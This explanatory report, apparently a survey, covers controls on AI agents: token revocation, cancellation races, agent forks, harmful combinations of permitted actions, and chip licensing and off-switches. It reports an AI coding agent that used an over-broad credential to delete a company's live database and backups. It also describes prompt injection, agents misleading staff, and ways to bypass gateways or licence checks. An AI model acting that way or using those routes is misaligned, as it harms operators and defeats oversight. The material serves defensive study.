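Offline checking suits agents with unreliable connections but makes cancellation hard. If the company cancels the middle token in the invoice chain, a gateway that checks tokens offline will still accept the helper's token until 10:30. The company can avoid this by also sending cancellations to the gateway, but the gateway then loses some of the independence that offline checking provides.

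### Agents with more than one source of authority

Agents don't always form a simple chain. The travel-booking agent might also use the currency helper, in which case the helper should keep working for it after the backlog agent loses its authority. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define which agents should stop when someone cancels a delegation:

agents to stop = agents reachable from an issuer before the cancellation − agents still reachable afterwards

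An agent is reachable if at least one unbroken chain of delegations leads to it. Under this rule, the helper stays active because the chain through the travel-booking agent is intact. A system that stops everything below the cancelled delegation would wrongly stop the helper and any agents it had started. AgentCap can avoid this error because it can cancel single tokens instead of switching off whole agents or branches. Each token has its own chain, so the helper would lose one token and keep the other.

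Cancellations can also interact. If the company cancels the delegations from the backlog agent and the travel-booking agent together, the helper should stop. A program that checks each cancellation separately will find another chain remaining each time and leave the helper running. VERA therefore removes both delegations before recalculating.

The rule's developers tested it on 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents. In 13 of them, at least one agent had several sources of authority. Over repeated runs, the rule kept shared agents running in 320 cases where the simpler method would have stopped them. These figures depend on the chosen workflows and don't show how common sharing is in practice. The rule assumes that one source of authority is enough, so it would be wrong for a payment that needs approval from two departments.

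A company may also be unable to reach agents that belong to someone else. If the currency helper delegates work to a bank's agent, the company won't find that agent by searching its own records. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, treats this as the main change when agents from several organisations work together, because no single organisation can reach all the agents on its own. The bank's gateways would have to recognise the company's cancellations, so the company and the bank would need an agreement.

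### Heartbeats

A heartbeat credential works only while its holder receives regular signed messages, so the company can end an agent's authority by not sending them. This works even if the company can't reach the agent, and it is similar to renewing very short-lived tokens.

In a chain, the helper's heartbeat must depend on the backlog agent's. If the backlog agent could produce valid heartbeats by itself, it could keep its helper active after losing its own authority. Deochake's *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (2026) applies the idea to groups of agents. Liu and colleagues modelled that scheme in their comparison, using its published timings of 10 and 30 seconds and several delivery paths. The modelled scheme needed 12 messages per gateway, above their limit of 8.1, and failed their test for evidence because a missing heartbeat doesn't show whether someone cancelled the credential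 or the network failed.

### When a gateway never gets the message

A company may believe that a cancellation has worked because the receiving system acknowledged it. Liu and colleagues show why this is unsafe by dividing a cancellation into six stages:

1. The issuer records the cancellation.
2. The sender queues a signed event.
3. The receiver acknowledges the event.
4. The receiver stores it.
5. Every gateway starts refusing the token and confirms this.
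6. No forbidden call takes effect during a set period.

The first four stages can succeed while a gateway still has the old information. To test this, the researchers set up 16 cloud machines, including eight gateways. Keycloak, an open-source identity server, sent CAEP events to two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. After each cancellation, they replayed 225 calls, each of which would create a file or database entry if a gateway let it through. They counted the files and entries directly instead of relying on the gateways' responses.

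When everything was working, no call took effect. The researchers then blocked only the connection between the second receiver and its gateways. The receiver still acknowledged and stored the cancellation, but 112 of the 225 calls took effect. When they restored the connection, the number returned to zero. They got the same counts in all 30 rounds, and again in 30 rounds on a separate set of machines.

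The figure of 112 is the number of calls the researchers had assigned to the four isolated gateways, so it doesn't estimate how often cancellations fail. The experiment shows what happens after this fault, but not how common it is.

Another test used a live agent that could change its plan when calls were refused. The researchers cancelled its authority after its first tool call. When the cancellation reached the gateways, the agent made 31 further calls over 20 runs, and the gateways refused them all. When the fault kept the cancellation from reaching the gateways, the agent made 344 further calls, and the gateways allowed them all, resulting in 145 changes. The agent passed only 4 of 60 task runs, so its behaviour may differ from that of an agent doing useful work.

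Adding a second delivery method doesn't necessarily fix the fault. In the researchers' tests, a receiver could poll Keycloak for cancellations, but Keycloak stopped treating a cancellation as pending once a receiver had acknowledged it. The issuer would do better to keep each cancellation pending until every gateway confirms it, and to resend it to those that don't. P in the exposure formula runs until the last gateway refuses the token. If a gateway stays isolated, only the token's expiry limits the damage.

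### Calls already under way

A gateway can't take back a call it has already forwarded. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested how six open-source agent frameworks handle this, using small scripted workflows without a language model. In all six, it found cases where the framework reported a run as cancelled, but the tool's action took effect afterwards.

In the five Python frameworks, this happened with tools that ran in a separate worker thread, which the cancellation didn't interrupt. Three of those frameworks cancelled cleanly when the same action ran as ordinary asynchronous code. The JavaScript version of LangGraph failed even then. An operator who presses "cancel" usually can't see which kind of tool the agent is using.

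Time limits had similar problems. In three frameworks, an action could take effect after the software reported a timeout. CrewAI reported the timeout only once the action had finished. The OpenAI Agents SDK didn't allow its time limit to be attached to a tool it couldn't interrupt, which at least reveals the problem before the agent starts work.

Waiting for a person's approval didn't reliably hold back other actions either. If the agent proposed two actions in the same step and only one needed approval, the other could go ahead during the wait. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request took effect before anyone decided, while none of the 694 actions scheduled for later did. A reviewer who wants to reject a whole plan may therefore find that part of it has already been carried out.

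Khan also tested Temporal, a system for running long jobs. A tool that sent Temporal regular progress reports received the cancellation and stopped, but an otherwise identical tool that sent no reports completed its action. Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is a separate program that must approve every action just before it takes effect and rejects actions from a cancelled run. It blocked all the failures he had measured and added about a millisecond to each write, but it can't stop an action that reaches the outside world without passing through it.

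The agent's own software can also narrow the gap. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* compares checking for a stop once per step with checking before every tool call and every request to the model. Checking once per step takes less work but can let a tool start after the stop, which the more frequent checks prevent. A stop should also withdraw any open approval requests, since someone could otherwise approve an action for an agent that the company has already stopped. These race conditions are hard to test. One of the harness's stop tests failed once in ten runs, and nobody found the cause.

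### Queued orders and authority epochs

An approved action can also wait in a queue. Shajari uses a version number, the authority epoch, to identify outdated approvals. The number rises whenever the agent's authority changes, and each approval records the number at the time the agent received it.

Suppose a trading agent gets approval for an order under epoch 41, and the order enters a queue. New evidence then leads to a lower trading limit for the agent, so the epoch becomes 42. A gateway that checks epochs refuses the queued order, whereas a program that treats everything in the queue as approved would still place it. The agent must then obtain a complete new approval under epoch 42. The same check would also reject an old approval cached by the agent's software.

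The epoch also rises when the agent gains authority, so harmless orders may need a second approval. The gateway must also have the current epoch. An isolated gateway that still has 41 on record will accept the order, for the same reason it would accept a cancelled token.

The order can also go through if the epoch changes between the gateway's check and the broker's execution. Shajari therefore says the strength of the guarantee depends on how the check and the final action are joined. His tests used a local gateway in front of a simulated broker, so they don't show whether a real broker would refuse an outdated order. Cancelling the agent's authority doesn't reverse an order or payment that has already gone through.

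### Copies, forks, replacements and rollbacks

More than one invoice agent may be running when someone cancels "the invoice agent's token", because anyone with a model's weights can run many copies at once. *AI Identity* concludes that nobody can enforce uniqueness without tying an agent to particular hardware. If an agent stores its private key in an ordinary file, anyone who copies the agent's files also copies the key, and holder binding can't distinguish the copy from the original. The secure hardware that Ganesan proposes would prevent this, because nobody can export a key from it.

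Some agents also change their own code and create successors. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent with permission to spend 100 units that produces two modified versions of itself. Each passes its safety checks and receives the original's permission, so together they can spend 200. They may also combine permissions that were meant to stay separate, if one can read confidential data and the other can send messages outside.

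To prevent this, their design records every version and its authority in a central ledger. For example, the invoice agent might have had €10,000 to spend today and have used €4,000.

| Event | Authority that carries over |
|---|---|
| Someone copies the agent without approval | None |
| The agent forks into two approved versions | At most €6,000 between them, and the original loses its authority |
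| A new version replaces the agent | At most €6,000, and the old version loses its authority at the same moment |
| The company restores yesterday's version | None automatically; a new approval can grant at most €6,000 |

The ledger must record a replacement as one indivisible change. If it activated the new version first and crashed before disabling the old one, both could make payments. A rollback may restore a version that is byte-for-byte identical to one whose authority has ended, so the ledger gives the restored agent a new identity and still counts the €4,000 as spent. The agent can't approve its own successor, even through several differently named reviewers that are all under its control.

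Revoking an agent's authority also revokes that of every version descended from it, including versions that are offline. When an offline version reconnects and tries to act, the gateway finds the revoked ancestor and blocks the action. The version can continue only if an independent source grants it new authority.

Zhu and Wang ran 32 prepared cases through two implementations, and the system made the expected decision in all 64 runs. It also behaved correctly after 16 simulated crashes. However, the prototype doesn't cryptographically verify who is making a request. The guarantees also hold only if every version is in the ledger and every protected action passes through a gateway that checks the ledger.

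This makes the design hard to combine with fully offline tokens. Niyikiza's draft lets agents delegate without telling the issuer, but the ledger has to record each new version's share to stop the total from growing. An agent that can't reach the ledger must wait, even if it hasn't used its own share.

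## Harm that valid tokens do not prevent

Tokens limit an agent to the actions that a policy permits, and some permitted actions do harm. The invoice agent can send money to a thief if its token covers the payment, even when every signature is genuine, every token expires on time and every cancellation reaches every gateway.

### Permitted calls with the wrong purpose

Common software for building agents checks which tools an agent may use, but not what the agent does with them. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public source code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three limit the tools available to an agent (the "capability gates" of the title), but by default none of them compares the values in each call, such as the payee, with a fixed policy before the call takes effect. A capability token has the same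 gap if it names a tool but sets no limits on the values.

To demonstrate the problem, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain carried it out on a simulated payment system. His own gateway, ScopeGate, refused the identical call because the account was not on the operator's list. ScopeGate refuses every call unless it meets all of these conditions:

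- The policy covers the tool.
- Each restricted value, such as an account number, is on the operator's list.
- Any amount of money is a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
- A call that needs protection against repetition has a key from a trusted source.

ScopeGate refused all 48 calls in a prepared set of attempts to bypass it. In another test, an attacking model received the reason for each refusal and made 40 attempts. ScopeGate refused all 29 that were unauthorised calls. It accepted all ten legitimate calls in a separate test, although ten trials can't rule out a false-refusal rate as high as 26%. Mellafe Zuvic developed both the gateway and the tests, and he doesn't claim that ScopeGate is impossible to bypass.

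A policy can avoid blocking every first payment to a new supplier by instead checking where a value came from, as AgentCap does for payees. *ToolFence* (2026) describes another such design, in which a language model decides whether to grant an agent a permission that its policy lacks. The model receives the required source of each value but not the value itself. For example, it can require that the payee come from the user without receiving the account number the agent proposed.

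Either check would stop a payment to an account that appears only in a forged email, but neither would stop a payment to a registered supplier for goods that never arrived. The payee is in the register, the amount is within the limit, and both values come from trusted records. The payment is wrong because the goods never arrived, which the gateway can't observe.

Hospitals face the same problem when privacy law lets doctors use medical records only for certain purposes. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) proposes judging an action's purpose by the plan behind it. A referral is for treatment, for example, if the doctor chose it while planning how to treat the patient. An auditor lists the actions open to the doctor, estimates how well each outcome serves the purpose, and works out the best plans. If none of these plans includes the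 action, the doctor did not take it for that purpose.

In their example, a doctor sends a patient's X-ray to his own private practice for a special test. If the X-ray already showed the diagnosis, the test added nothing, so the doctor's purpose in sending the X-ray was not treatment. If the test was the patient's best option, sending the X-ray served both treatment and profit, and the auditor can't tell which motivated the doctor. The method can therefore prove some violations but can't prove that a doctor had a proper motive. Applied to the invoice agent, it would expose a search through personnel files, because no plan for paying invoices includes one, but it would miss the payment of a plausible but false invoice.

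*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) gives each token a purpose, such as summarising a contract, and its gateway compares this with the purpose stated in each request. Both purposes are only labels, which an agent can misuse. In the paper's tests, an agent that did so gained nothing, because its token also limited which data it could move and where it could send that data.

### Permitted actions that do harm together

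Suppose a customer-service agent has one token for reading customer records and another for sending email. A complaint arrives with a hidden instruction to look up fifty customers and send their details to an outside address. The gateway allows the agent to read the records and send the email because a valid token covers each action, so the customers' details leave the company even though every check worked correctly.

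This can happen without an attacker. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a salary spreadsheet, combines it with public figures and emails the summary to a distribution list. Reviewing each tool separately doesn't reveal the problem. In an example from *ToolGuardian* (2026), a database reader and a program for updating projects on GitHub both pass a security review, but an agent that uses one after the other can send private data to an outside service.

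The company could forbid any agent from holding permission to read records and permission to send email in the same session, as AgentCap's policies do. The rule has to account for what the agent has already read, because the records stay in the model's context even if the token for reading them expires after 30 seconds. An issuer that checked only unexpired tokens would then sign a token for sending email.

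In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested a guard that records whether an agent has read data. Once the agent has, the guard asks a person to approve any call that could send data out, unless every destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded runs, including 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. The guard would have asked for approval before that action in all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes. Over 1,209 harmless runs, the guard asked 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule. It caught the 11 additional attacks only because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible way to send data out. A replay also can't show whether a person would have refused.

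A complete ban would prevent the customer-service agent from looking up an order and replying to the customer. Narrower tokens avoid this conflict. One token could permit reading a single customer's record, and the other could permit email only to the address in that record.

The company could also give the two permissions to different agents, but if the agents share a file, one can write customer details to it and the other can read and send them. The defence in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) therefore tracks the file as well as the agents. Once the second agent has read the file, it cannot send anything until an authorised step has removed the sensitive content.

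### Why reviewing combinations becomes unmanageable

A policy with n permissions has n(n − 1)/2 pairs for a reviewer to consider. Suresh and Gao's analysis program classified all 28 pairs in their customer-service policy and all 55 in their banking policy, which has 11 permissions. Larger policies have too many combinations for people to review, especially if some harms need more than two permissions.

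| Permissions | Pairs | Groups of three | All groups of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 56 | 247 |
| 11 | 55 | 165 | 2,036 |
| 30 | 435 | 4,060 | about 1.07 billion |
| 651 | 211,575 | about 45.8 million | about 10¹⁹⁶ |

For example, an agent may have permission to read customer records, save files in an internal folder and make that folder public. Any two of these may be acceptable, but all three together can expose the records. AgentCap can't forbid only the combination of all three, because Suresh and Gao convert a rule against three groups of permissions into rules against each pair. The company would have to stop the agent from saving customer records internally to stop it from publishing them.

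Software can check one set of permissions much faster than it can check every set. The method in *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) starts with the permissions in a set, adds everything they jointly make possible, and repeats this until nothing new appears. If the result includes a forbidden outcome, the set is unsafe. The method works only if someone has described what each combination makes possible. Spera, who works for a company that builds AI systems and has a provisional patent on the method, acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is old.

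The last row of the table comes from a real collection, the ClawHub registry. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) scanned 1,520 of its skills and found 651 that were individually safe under their rules. They then checked every pair of those 651 against ten forbidden combinations, such as reading files and sending data over the network, and the scanner flagged 47,075 pairs, or 22%. A person audited a sample of 200 matches with help from two language models. The results imply that about 18% of all matches were real risks, so a reviewer would have to examine five or six matches, on average, to find one.

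Restricting the data can replace much of this review. In ChainCaps, every piece of data has a set of permitted destinations. When a tool combines several pieces, the result may go only where all of them may go:

destinations(result) = destinations(input 1) ∩ destinations(input 2) ∩ … ∩ destinations the tool allows

If customer records may appear only on internal screens and a public price list may go anywhere, a letter that uses both may appear only on internal screens. The gateway would block any attempt to email it. The company describes each source and tool once and doesn't have to describe each combination, so the work grows only with the number of sources and tools.

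Jiang and colleagues tested this with five models on 82 tasks designed to expose such problems. Attacks succeeded in 25% to 68% of runs without ChainCaps, depending on the model, and in at most 4.8% with it. The models still completed at least 96% of the legitimate tasks. But the gateway can't detect which parts of a model's context influenced its output, so it restricts everything the model writes after reading sensitive data. On a set of difficult legitimate tasks, its wrongful refusal rate was 45%, or 20% when it reset the restrictions between tasks.

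The descriptions also have to be good. In a separate comparison, ChainCaps blocked every attack when it used descriptions from experts, but only 27% of attacks when it used naive ones. The naive descriptions also halved the completion of legitimate tasks.

### Harm through text

A token for sending messages limits who may receive them, but usually not what they contain. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove a general limit of such checks. Suppose a gateway checks the sender, the stated purpose, the data's labels and the destination, but not the content or amount of data. If it lets an agent post a harmless comment on a public page, it must also let the agent post a secret there under the same labels, because the two requests are identical in everything it checks.

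In tests of 26 attacks, most of them within the agent's authority, DelegateGuard let three through. All three leaked information in public comments that the agent had permission to write on software code. A filter that searched outgoing text for the secret information stopped every leak, but it also blocked four of five legitimate messages. The company therefore needs a way to approve the particular content an agent releases, as well as its use of the channel.

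Text can also do harm without revealing anything. Suppose the gateway refuses a payment because the new bank account appears only in an email. The agent then writes to the finance team, "The supplier has confirmed its new bank details. Please update the register." An employee who believes this and changes the register becomes the confused deputy. The thief's account details now come from a trusted source, so the next payment passes every check. The agent has used only its permission to write to colleagues.

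A gateway in front of the tools can't stop this, which is also why AgentCap missed attacks that aimed only to make the model write something. The company can protect the register by requiring employees to phone the supplier, on a number already on file, before they change bank details. It can also show reviewers the original email next to the agent's summary. But many decisions have no such check. A manager who asks the agent whether a supplier is reliable, and gets a false answer, may sign a bad contract without anyone presenting a token.

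### Authority outside the scheme

A gateway controls only the calls that pass through it. The invoice agent might find a permanent key to the payment service in a configuration file, connect directly to the bank, or use an older tool that does not require a token. Any of these would let it bypass the limits set by its payment token. In 2026, AI developers' own agents reached real systems that they were not authorised to use.

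PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, lost a database through a credential of this sort. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, an AI coding agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem. It tried to fix the problem with another token, which was meant for a limited function but gave broad permissions at the company's cloud provider. The agent used one call to delete the live database and the backups stored with it, and the provider required no confirmation. The account comes mainly from the company's founder, Jer Crane.

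The token gave no protection here because its permissions were much wider than its intended use. A company adopting capability tokens therefore has to find its old credentials and remove or narrow them before the new ones can limit what agents do. Tran-Truong and colleagues also propose blocking agents from opening direct network connections to arbitrary machines. The payment service should accept instructions only from the gateway, so that an agent that finds another route still can't pay anyone.

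### Damage done before a token expires

In Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. A token that expired after 30 seconds and allowed only one call would have permitted it, provided the policy allowed the deletion. Expiry and revocation only block later actions, so neither would have undone the deletion.

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were: someone recorded the earlier state in full, the person or agent responsible can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it. A backup is therefore not always enough to reverse an action. A leaked customer list, for example, fails the third condition even if the company deletes every copy it can find.

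They sorted 536 tools into five classes by how far someone could undo their effects. Most of the tools only read data. Of the 203 that did more, 115 were in the least reversible class. The labels are drafts and may overstate how reversible the effects are. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI assistant's help, he agreed with 75 and rated the effects of another 67 tools as harder to undo than labeled.

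Undoing a change can also destroy later work. Suppose the invoice agent damages the supplier register at 10:00, and a colleague adds a new supplier at 10:20. Restoring the 09:59 backup repairs the damage but deletes the new supplier. Waghmare and Sufi saw this in their experiments with files and databases. Merging the old and new versions preserved the later changes when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but a person had to resolve overlapping changes.

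Few agent systems offer even this much. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other records over long periods, finds that the main gap is the ability to undo an agent's effects, and that this ability is rarest for external effects such as payments and deletions.

Delaying an action's effect helps more than shortening the token. Suppose the company holds each payment for a time H before releasing the money, and discovers a theft a time D after the first fraudulent payment. It can cancel every payment it hasn't yet released, so it loses only the payments made during the first

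D − H

or none if H is at least as long as D. If an accountant finds the theft after 24 hours, a two-hour hold still loses 22 hours of fraudulent payments, while a two-day hold loses nothing. Honest suppliers would wait two days for their money, so the company might hold only payments to accounts it hasn't used before. Similarly, a database can keep deleted records for a month before erasing them. An email has no equivalent once it arrives, so the company has to check it before it goes out.

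### What a guarantee would require

At most, a token scheme can guarantee that an agent never takes an action the policy forbids, even if the agent is following an injected instruction, making a mistake or pursuing its own aims. This guarantee holds only if every consequential action passes through the gateway, the policy is correct, and neither the gateway nor the issuer's keys have been compromised.

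The gateway's log can't show that every action passed through the gateway, because it contains only the calls that did. The company can compare the log with records kept elsewhere. For example, a payment on the bank statement with no matching log entry shows that there is another route, but the company discovers this only after the money has gone.

Policy errors that let attacks through can be hard to notice. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested 11 versions of their policies against 45 attacks and 45 legitimate tasks. Adding one outside destination for convenience let 30 attacks succeed and blocked no legitimate work, so nobody would have had reason to complain. Three other mistakes, including a missing permission, blocked all 45 legitimate tasks, which staff would notice at once. Complaints therefore tend to loosen a policy over time, so the company has to look for excessive permissions deliberately,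 for example by running known attacks against each new version.

Gateways can also contain ordinary programming errors. An early version of ScopeGate enforced its payment limit by checking whether the amount was greater than the limit. One of Mellafe Zuvic's tests replaced the amount with NaN, a value that means "not a number". Checking whether NaN is greater than any number returns false, so the gateway accepted the call. He corrected the check to require a finite number within the permitted range. An error like this affects every agent behind the gateway, including those whose tokens have the strictest limits.

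## Chips that stop without a renewed licence

A company that runs a gateway could disconnect it and let its agents call tools directly, and a thief who stole the servers would have no reason to install one. Offline licensing moves the check into the AI chip. The chip counts its own use and halts when its licence runs out, so it needs no network connection.

Two reports proposed the idea in January 2024. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, then worked out a minimal version that a chipmaker could add to existing chips by updating their firmware, the built-in software that starts and runs a chip. He wanted to support US export controls on AI chips by making a smuggled chip stop when its licence ran out. A regulator could also halt many more chips by withholding licences if someone found dangerous abilities in a new AI system. The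 design was an early proposal that nobody had built, and Petrie calls it a "somewhat opinionated best guess".

### The licence and the chip's checks

A licence is a small file with three entries: the number of clock cycles it allows, the identifier of the one chip it is for, and a licence number. A clock cycle is one tick of the chip's internal clock. Petrie chose cycles because they closely track how long a chip has been in use and every AI chip can count them. The regulator signs the file with a private key, and the chip's firmware contains the matching public key.

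When the chip starts up, or when it has used up its previous allowance, it goes through these steps:

1. It looks in its memory for a licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is a sensible number (not negative, for example), and that the signature is the regulator's.
3. If no licence passes, the chip reports that it needs one and refuses to compute.
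4. If a licence passes, the chip permanently records the licence number and adds the allowance to its usage meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts and returns to the first step.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. If the chip runs at 1.7 billion cycles a second, an assumed but realistic speed, the licence lasts

10¹⁵ ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

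The licence is measured in days of use and has no expiry date, so an owner who puts it aside can still use it a year later. A software token, by contrast, expires even if the agent has done nothing.

### How permanent memory limits the speed of a pause

The chip has to record used licences in memory that its owner can't rewrite. With ordinary flash memory, the owner could restore an earlier copy of the record and use the same licence again. Petrie suggests storing the record in eFuses, tiny fuses that a chip can burn but not restore. Chips that block old firmware already need memory of this kind, but he guesses that only "10s or 100s" of bits are free.

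If each licence uses up one bit, the number of free bits determines how short the licences can be. For a chip that runs continuously for five years:

| Free bits | Shortest licence that lasts five years |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6 months |
| 100 | 18 days |
| 268 | 6.8 days |
| 2,000 | 22 hours |

With Petrie's example licence, a chip with 100 free bits would run out of them after 681 days. If a regulator stopped issuing 18-day licences, chips would halt after nine days on average, and the last would halt within 18 days.

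Restarts make this worse because, in Petrie's design, a chip loses the rest of its current allowance when it powers off, so each restart uses up another licence and another bit. If a chip loses power at random every m days on average, a licence of L days lasts an average of m(1 − e^(−L/m)) days. With an average of one power loss a month, 100 licences would each have to be about 28 days long to last five years in total.

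### Stocks of unused licences

Petrie wants chips to hold several licences at once, so that a delay at the regulator doesn't interrupt lawful work. Those licences would also keep a chip running after the regulator refuses to issue more. A chip with k unused licences of length L can run for up to (k + 1)L after the refusal.

| Unused licences per chip | 1-day licences | 6.8-day licences | 18-day licences |
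|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 day | 7 days | 18 days |
| 1 | 2 days | 14 days | 36 days |
| 5 | 6 days | 41 days | 108 days |
| 10 | 11 days | 75 days | 198 days |

If the regulator refused renewal on 1 January, an owner with ten 18-day licences per chip could keep computing until the middle of July. That could be long enough to finish the training run that worried the regulator.

To prevent stockpiling, Petrie proposes that the regulator issue more licences only after the chip sends a signed report of its own state, proving that it has used its earlier ones. This keeps the stock at the level the regulator has chosen, but the regulator still has to choose between a slow pause and frequent interruptions.

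An expiry date would also help. *Resourced Authority* (2026) describes licences that contain both a computing budget and an expiry date, so a stock of licences that expires at the end of the month can be used for a month at most. The chip would then need a clock that its owner can't set back, even while the power is off.

Petrie's alternative for chips without suitable memory avoids both problems. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request containing random data, and the regulator signs an answer that works only for that request. Nobody can prepare such answers in advance or reuse them. But the owner has to contact the regulator after every restart, and a chip that restarts while the regulator is unavailable stays off.

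### Ways around the licence

Petrie goes through the ways an owner might evade the scheme and suggests defences for most of them.

| Weakness | Defence | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware altered to leave out licensing | The chip starts only with firmware its maker has signed | Someone could steal the maker's key or bribe an employee |
| Genuine firmware from before licensing | A counter that only goes up sets the oldest version allowed | The owner must first install the update that raises the counter |
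| The same licence used twice | A permanent record of licence numbers | Permanent memory is scarce |
| One licence shared among many chips | An identifier for each chip that is hard to change | A chip without one needs secure memory to store it |
| A meter that counts too little | Several meters, with the allowance forfeited if they disagree | Physical tampering is hard to rule out |
| Usage checks avoided | Checks tied to operations that the chip performs constantly | The protection depends on the chip's design |
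| A disabled halt | No general defence, because it depends on how the chip halts | The chip keeps running after its allowance has gone |

He worries most about attacks that are cheap to repeat on thousands of chips. Opening up a single chip with laboratory equipment gains an attacker little, since training a leading model takes a great many chips. A mistake in the firmware is more serious. If the maker signs and releases a version with a security flaw, an owner whose chips haven't been updated past that version can exploit the flaw indefinitely, even after the maker has fixed it. An owner who wants to evade licensing won't install the fix. The regulator could refuse licences to any chip that can't prove it has the current firmware, but that wouldn't help if the flaw lets the chip run without a licence.

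Several of his other defences are outside the chip. Inspectors could arrive unannounced to check for tampered or missing chips, and the regulator could stop issuing licences for the missing ones. Independent researchers could test the design and earn rewards for reporting faults. He doesn't want to leave this testing to chipmakers, who may care more about keeping costs down and not disturbing customers. The scheme also fails if someone steals the regulator's signing key, so protecting it is a job for institutions as well as engineers.

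O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a review based on a workshop of hardware, machine-learning and policy researchers, explain why all this is difficult. Much chip security protects a user's secrets from outsiders. Under licensing, the user may be the attacker, and has the chip in hand. They separate three settings:

- Attackers spend little and are anxious to avoid discovery.
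- Attackers spend heavily but still want to stay hidden.
- Attackers spend heavily and don't care who finds out.

Inspections may deter the first two groups but not the third. Petrie's firmware design seems best suited to the first group, because he accepts that it is vulnerable to physical attacks. O'Gara and colleagues say it is an open question whether chips' existing protections against unauthorised firmware are strong enough to secure a licensing system.

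The review also describes variations on this design. A chip without a licence could slow down instead of stopping, which would do less harm if the refusal was a mistake. The meter could count arithmetic operations, energy, or data sent between chips instead of clock cycles. Chips exchange a lot of data when training a large model, so limiting that data would affect large training runs more than work on a single chip. It would also affect large models that need several chips to answer users.

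### Off-switches built into the chip

Firmware enforcement can fail at a single point. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each new chip. Each block controls a simple but necessary part of the chip's work, such as routing data or adding numbers, and lets that part run only while the block has an allowance. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

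Each block's allowance is zero when the power comes on. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to the licensing authority. The authority signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature and adds to its allowance. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. Petrie calls this a deadman's switch. He prefers it to an "off" command because nobody can reliably send a command to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet.

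Because the random number is new each time, the blocks need no permanent record of old licences. This removes the 18-day limit, and Petrie assumes a licence every day or so. An owner also can't save licences for later, though the authority would have to avoid signing so many in a row that the chip builds up a large allowance. Random-number generators are hard to verify, so he would also include blocks that count their licences in permanent memory. About 2,000 bits per block would cover daily licences for five years. Other blocks would use different cryptography, or none, so that no single discovery could unlock them all.

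The blocks would take up little room on a chip. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100. Issuing the licences would be a bigger job. In one of his calculations, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day. The authority would have to sign two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second.

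Petrie also accepts that data centres which keep their chips offline for security may object to sending out about ten kilobytes of random-looking data at each renewal, because that data could hide stolen information. A fault in the blocks could lock out lawful users. The design is meant to stop a secret project with a billion dollars from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. Petrie treats resisting a determined government as a more ambitious goal. Nobody has yet tested either claim on a real chip.

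### Metered inference

Licences could also control models that are already in use. *How to not build AGI*, Anthony Aguirre's chapter in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes licensing inference (running a trained model) in small amounts. These would be measured in time, operations or perhaps tokens (here, the pieces of text a model processes), and the chip would need new permission after each amount. If the amounts are small enough, the authority could turn a model off almost at once by withholding the licence signal.

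Stopping chips by withholding renewal involves the same trade-off between speed and disruption as short-lived software tokens. Suppose each licence lasts one minute. Under Petrie's 2024 design, a chip with 100 free bits would use them all in 100 minutes. Under his 2025 design, a million chips with 1,000 blocks each would need almost 17 million signatures a second. The chips would also need a constant connection to the authority, so the licensing would no longer work offline, and an outage of more than a minute would stop them all. Petrie recommends licences that last for days so that operators have time to restore a broken connection or, if necessary, carry the data on a storage device. Licences that long would rule out Aguirre's near-instant switch.

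The licence also applies to chips, not models. Withholding licences from one data centre stops the copies of a model running there, but not copies on other chips that still have an allowance. Petrie suggests that future work could tie a licence to particular model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Aguirre concedes that limits on computation may become less effective as algorithms improve. He cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given result fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable AI systems improved at the same rate, a given allowance of computation would achieve three years from now what takes almost 16 times as much today. He also expects objections about privacy and surveillance, even if the authority sees only usage figures.

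In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) include offline licensing in a plan for a worldwide pause on the largest training runs. They combine it with chip registries, identity checks on buyers and limits on production, because licensing can't control chips that nobody knows about. They don't assume that the technology, institutions or political will are ready.

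### The state of the technology in 2026

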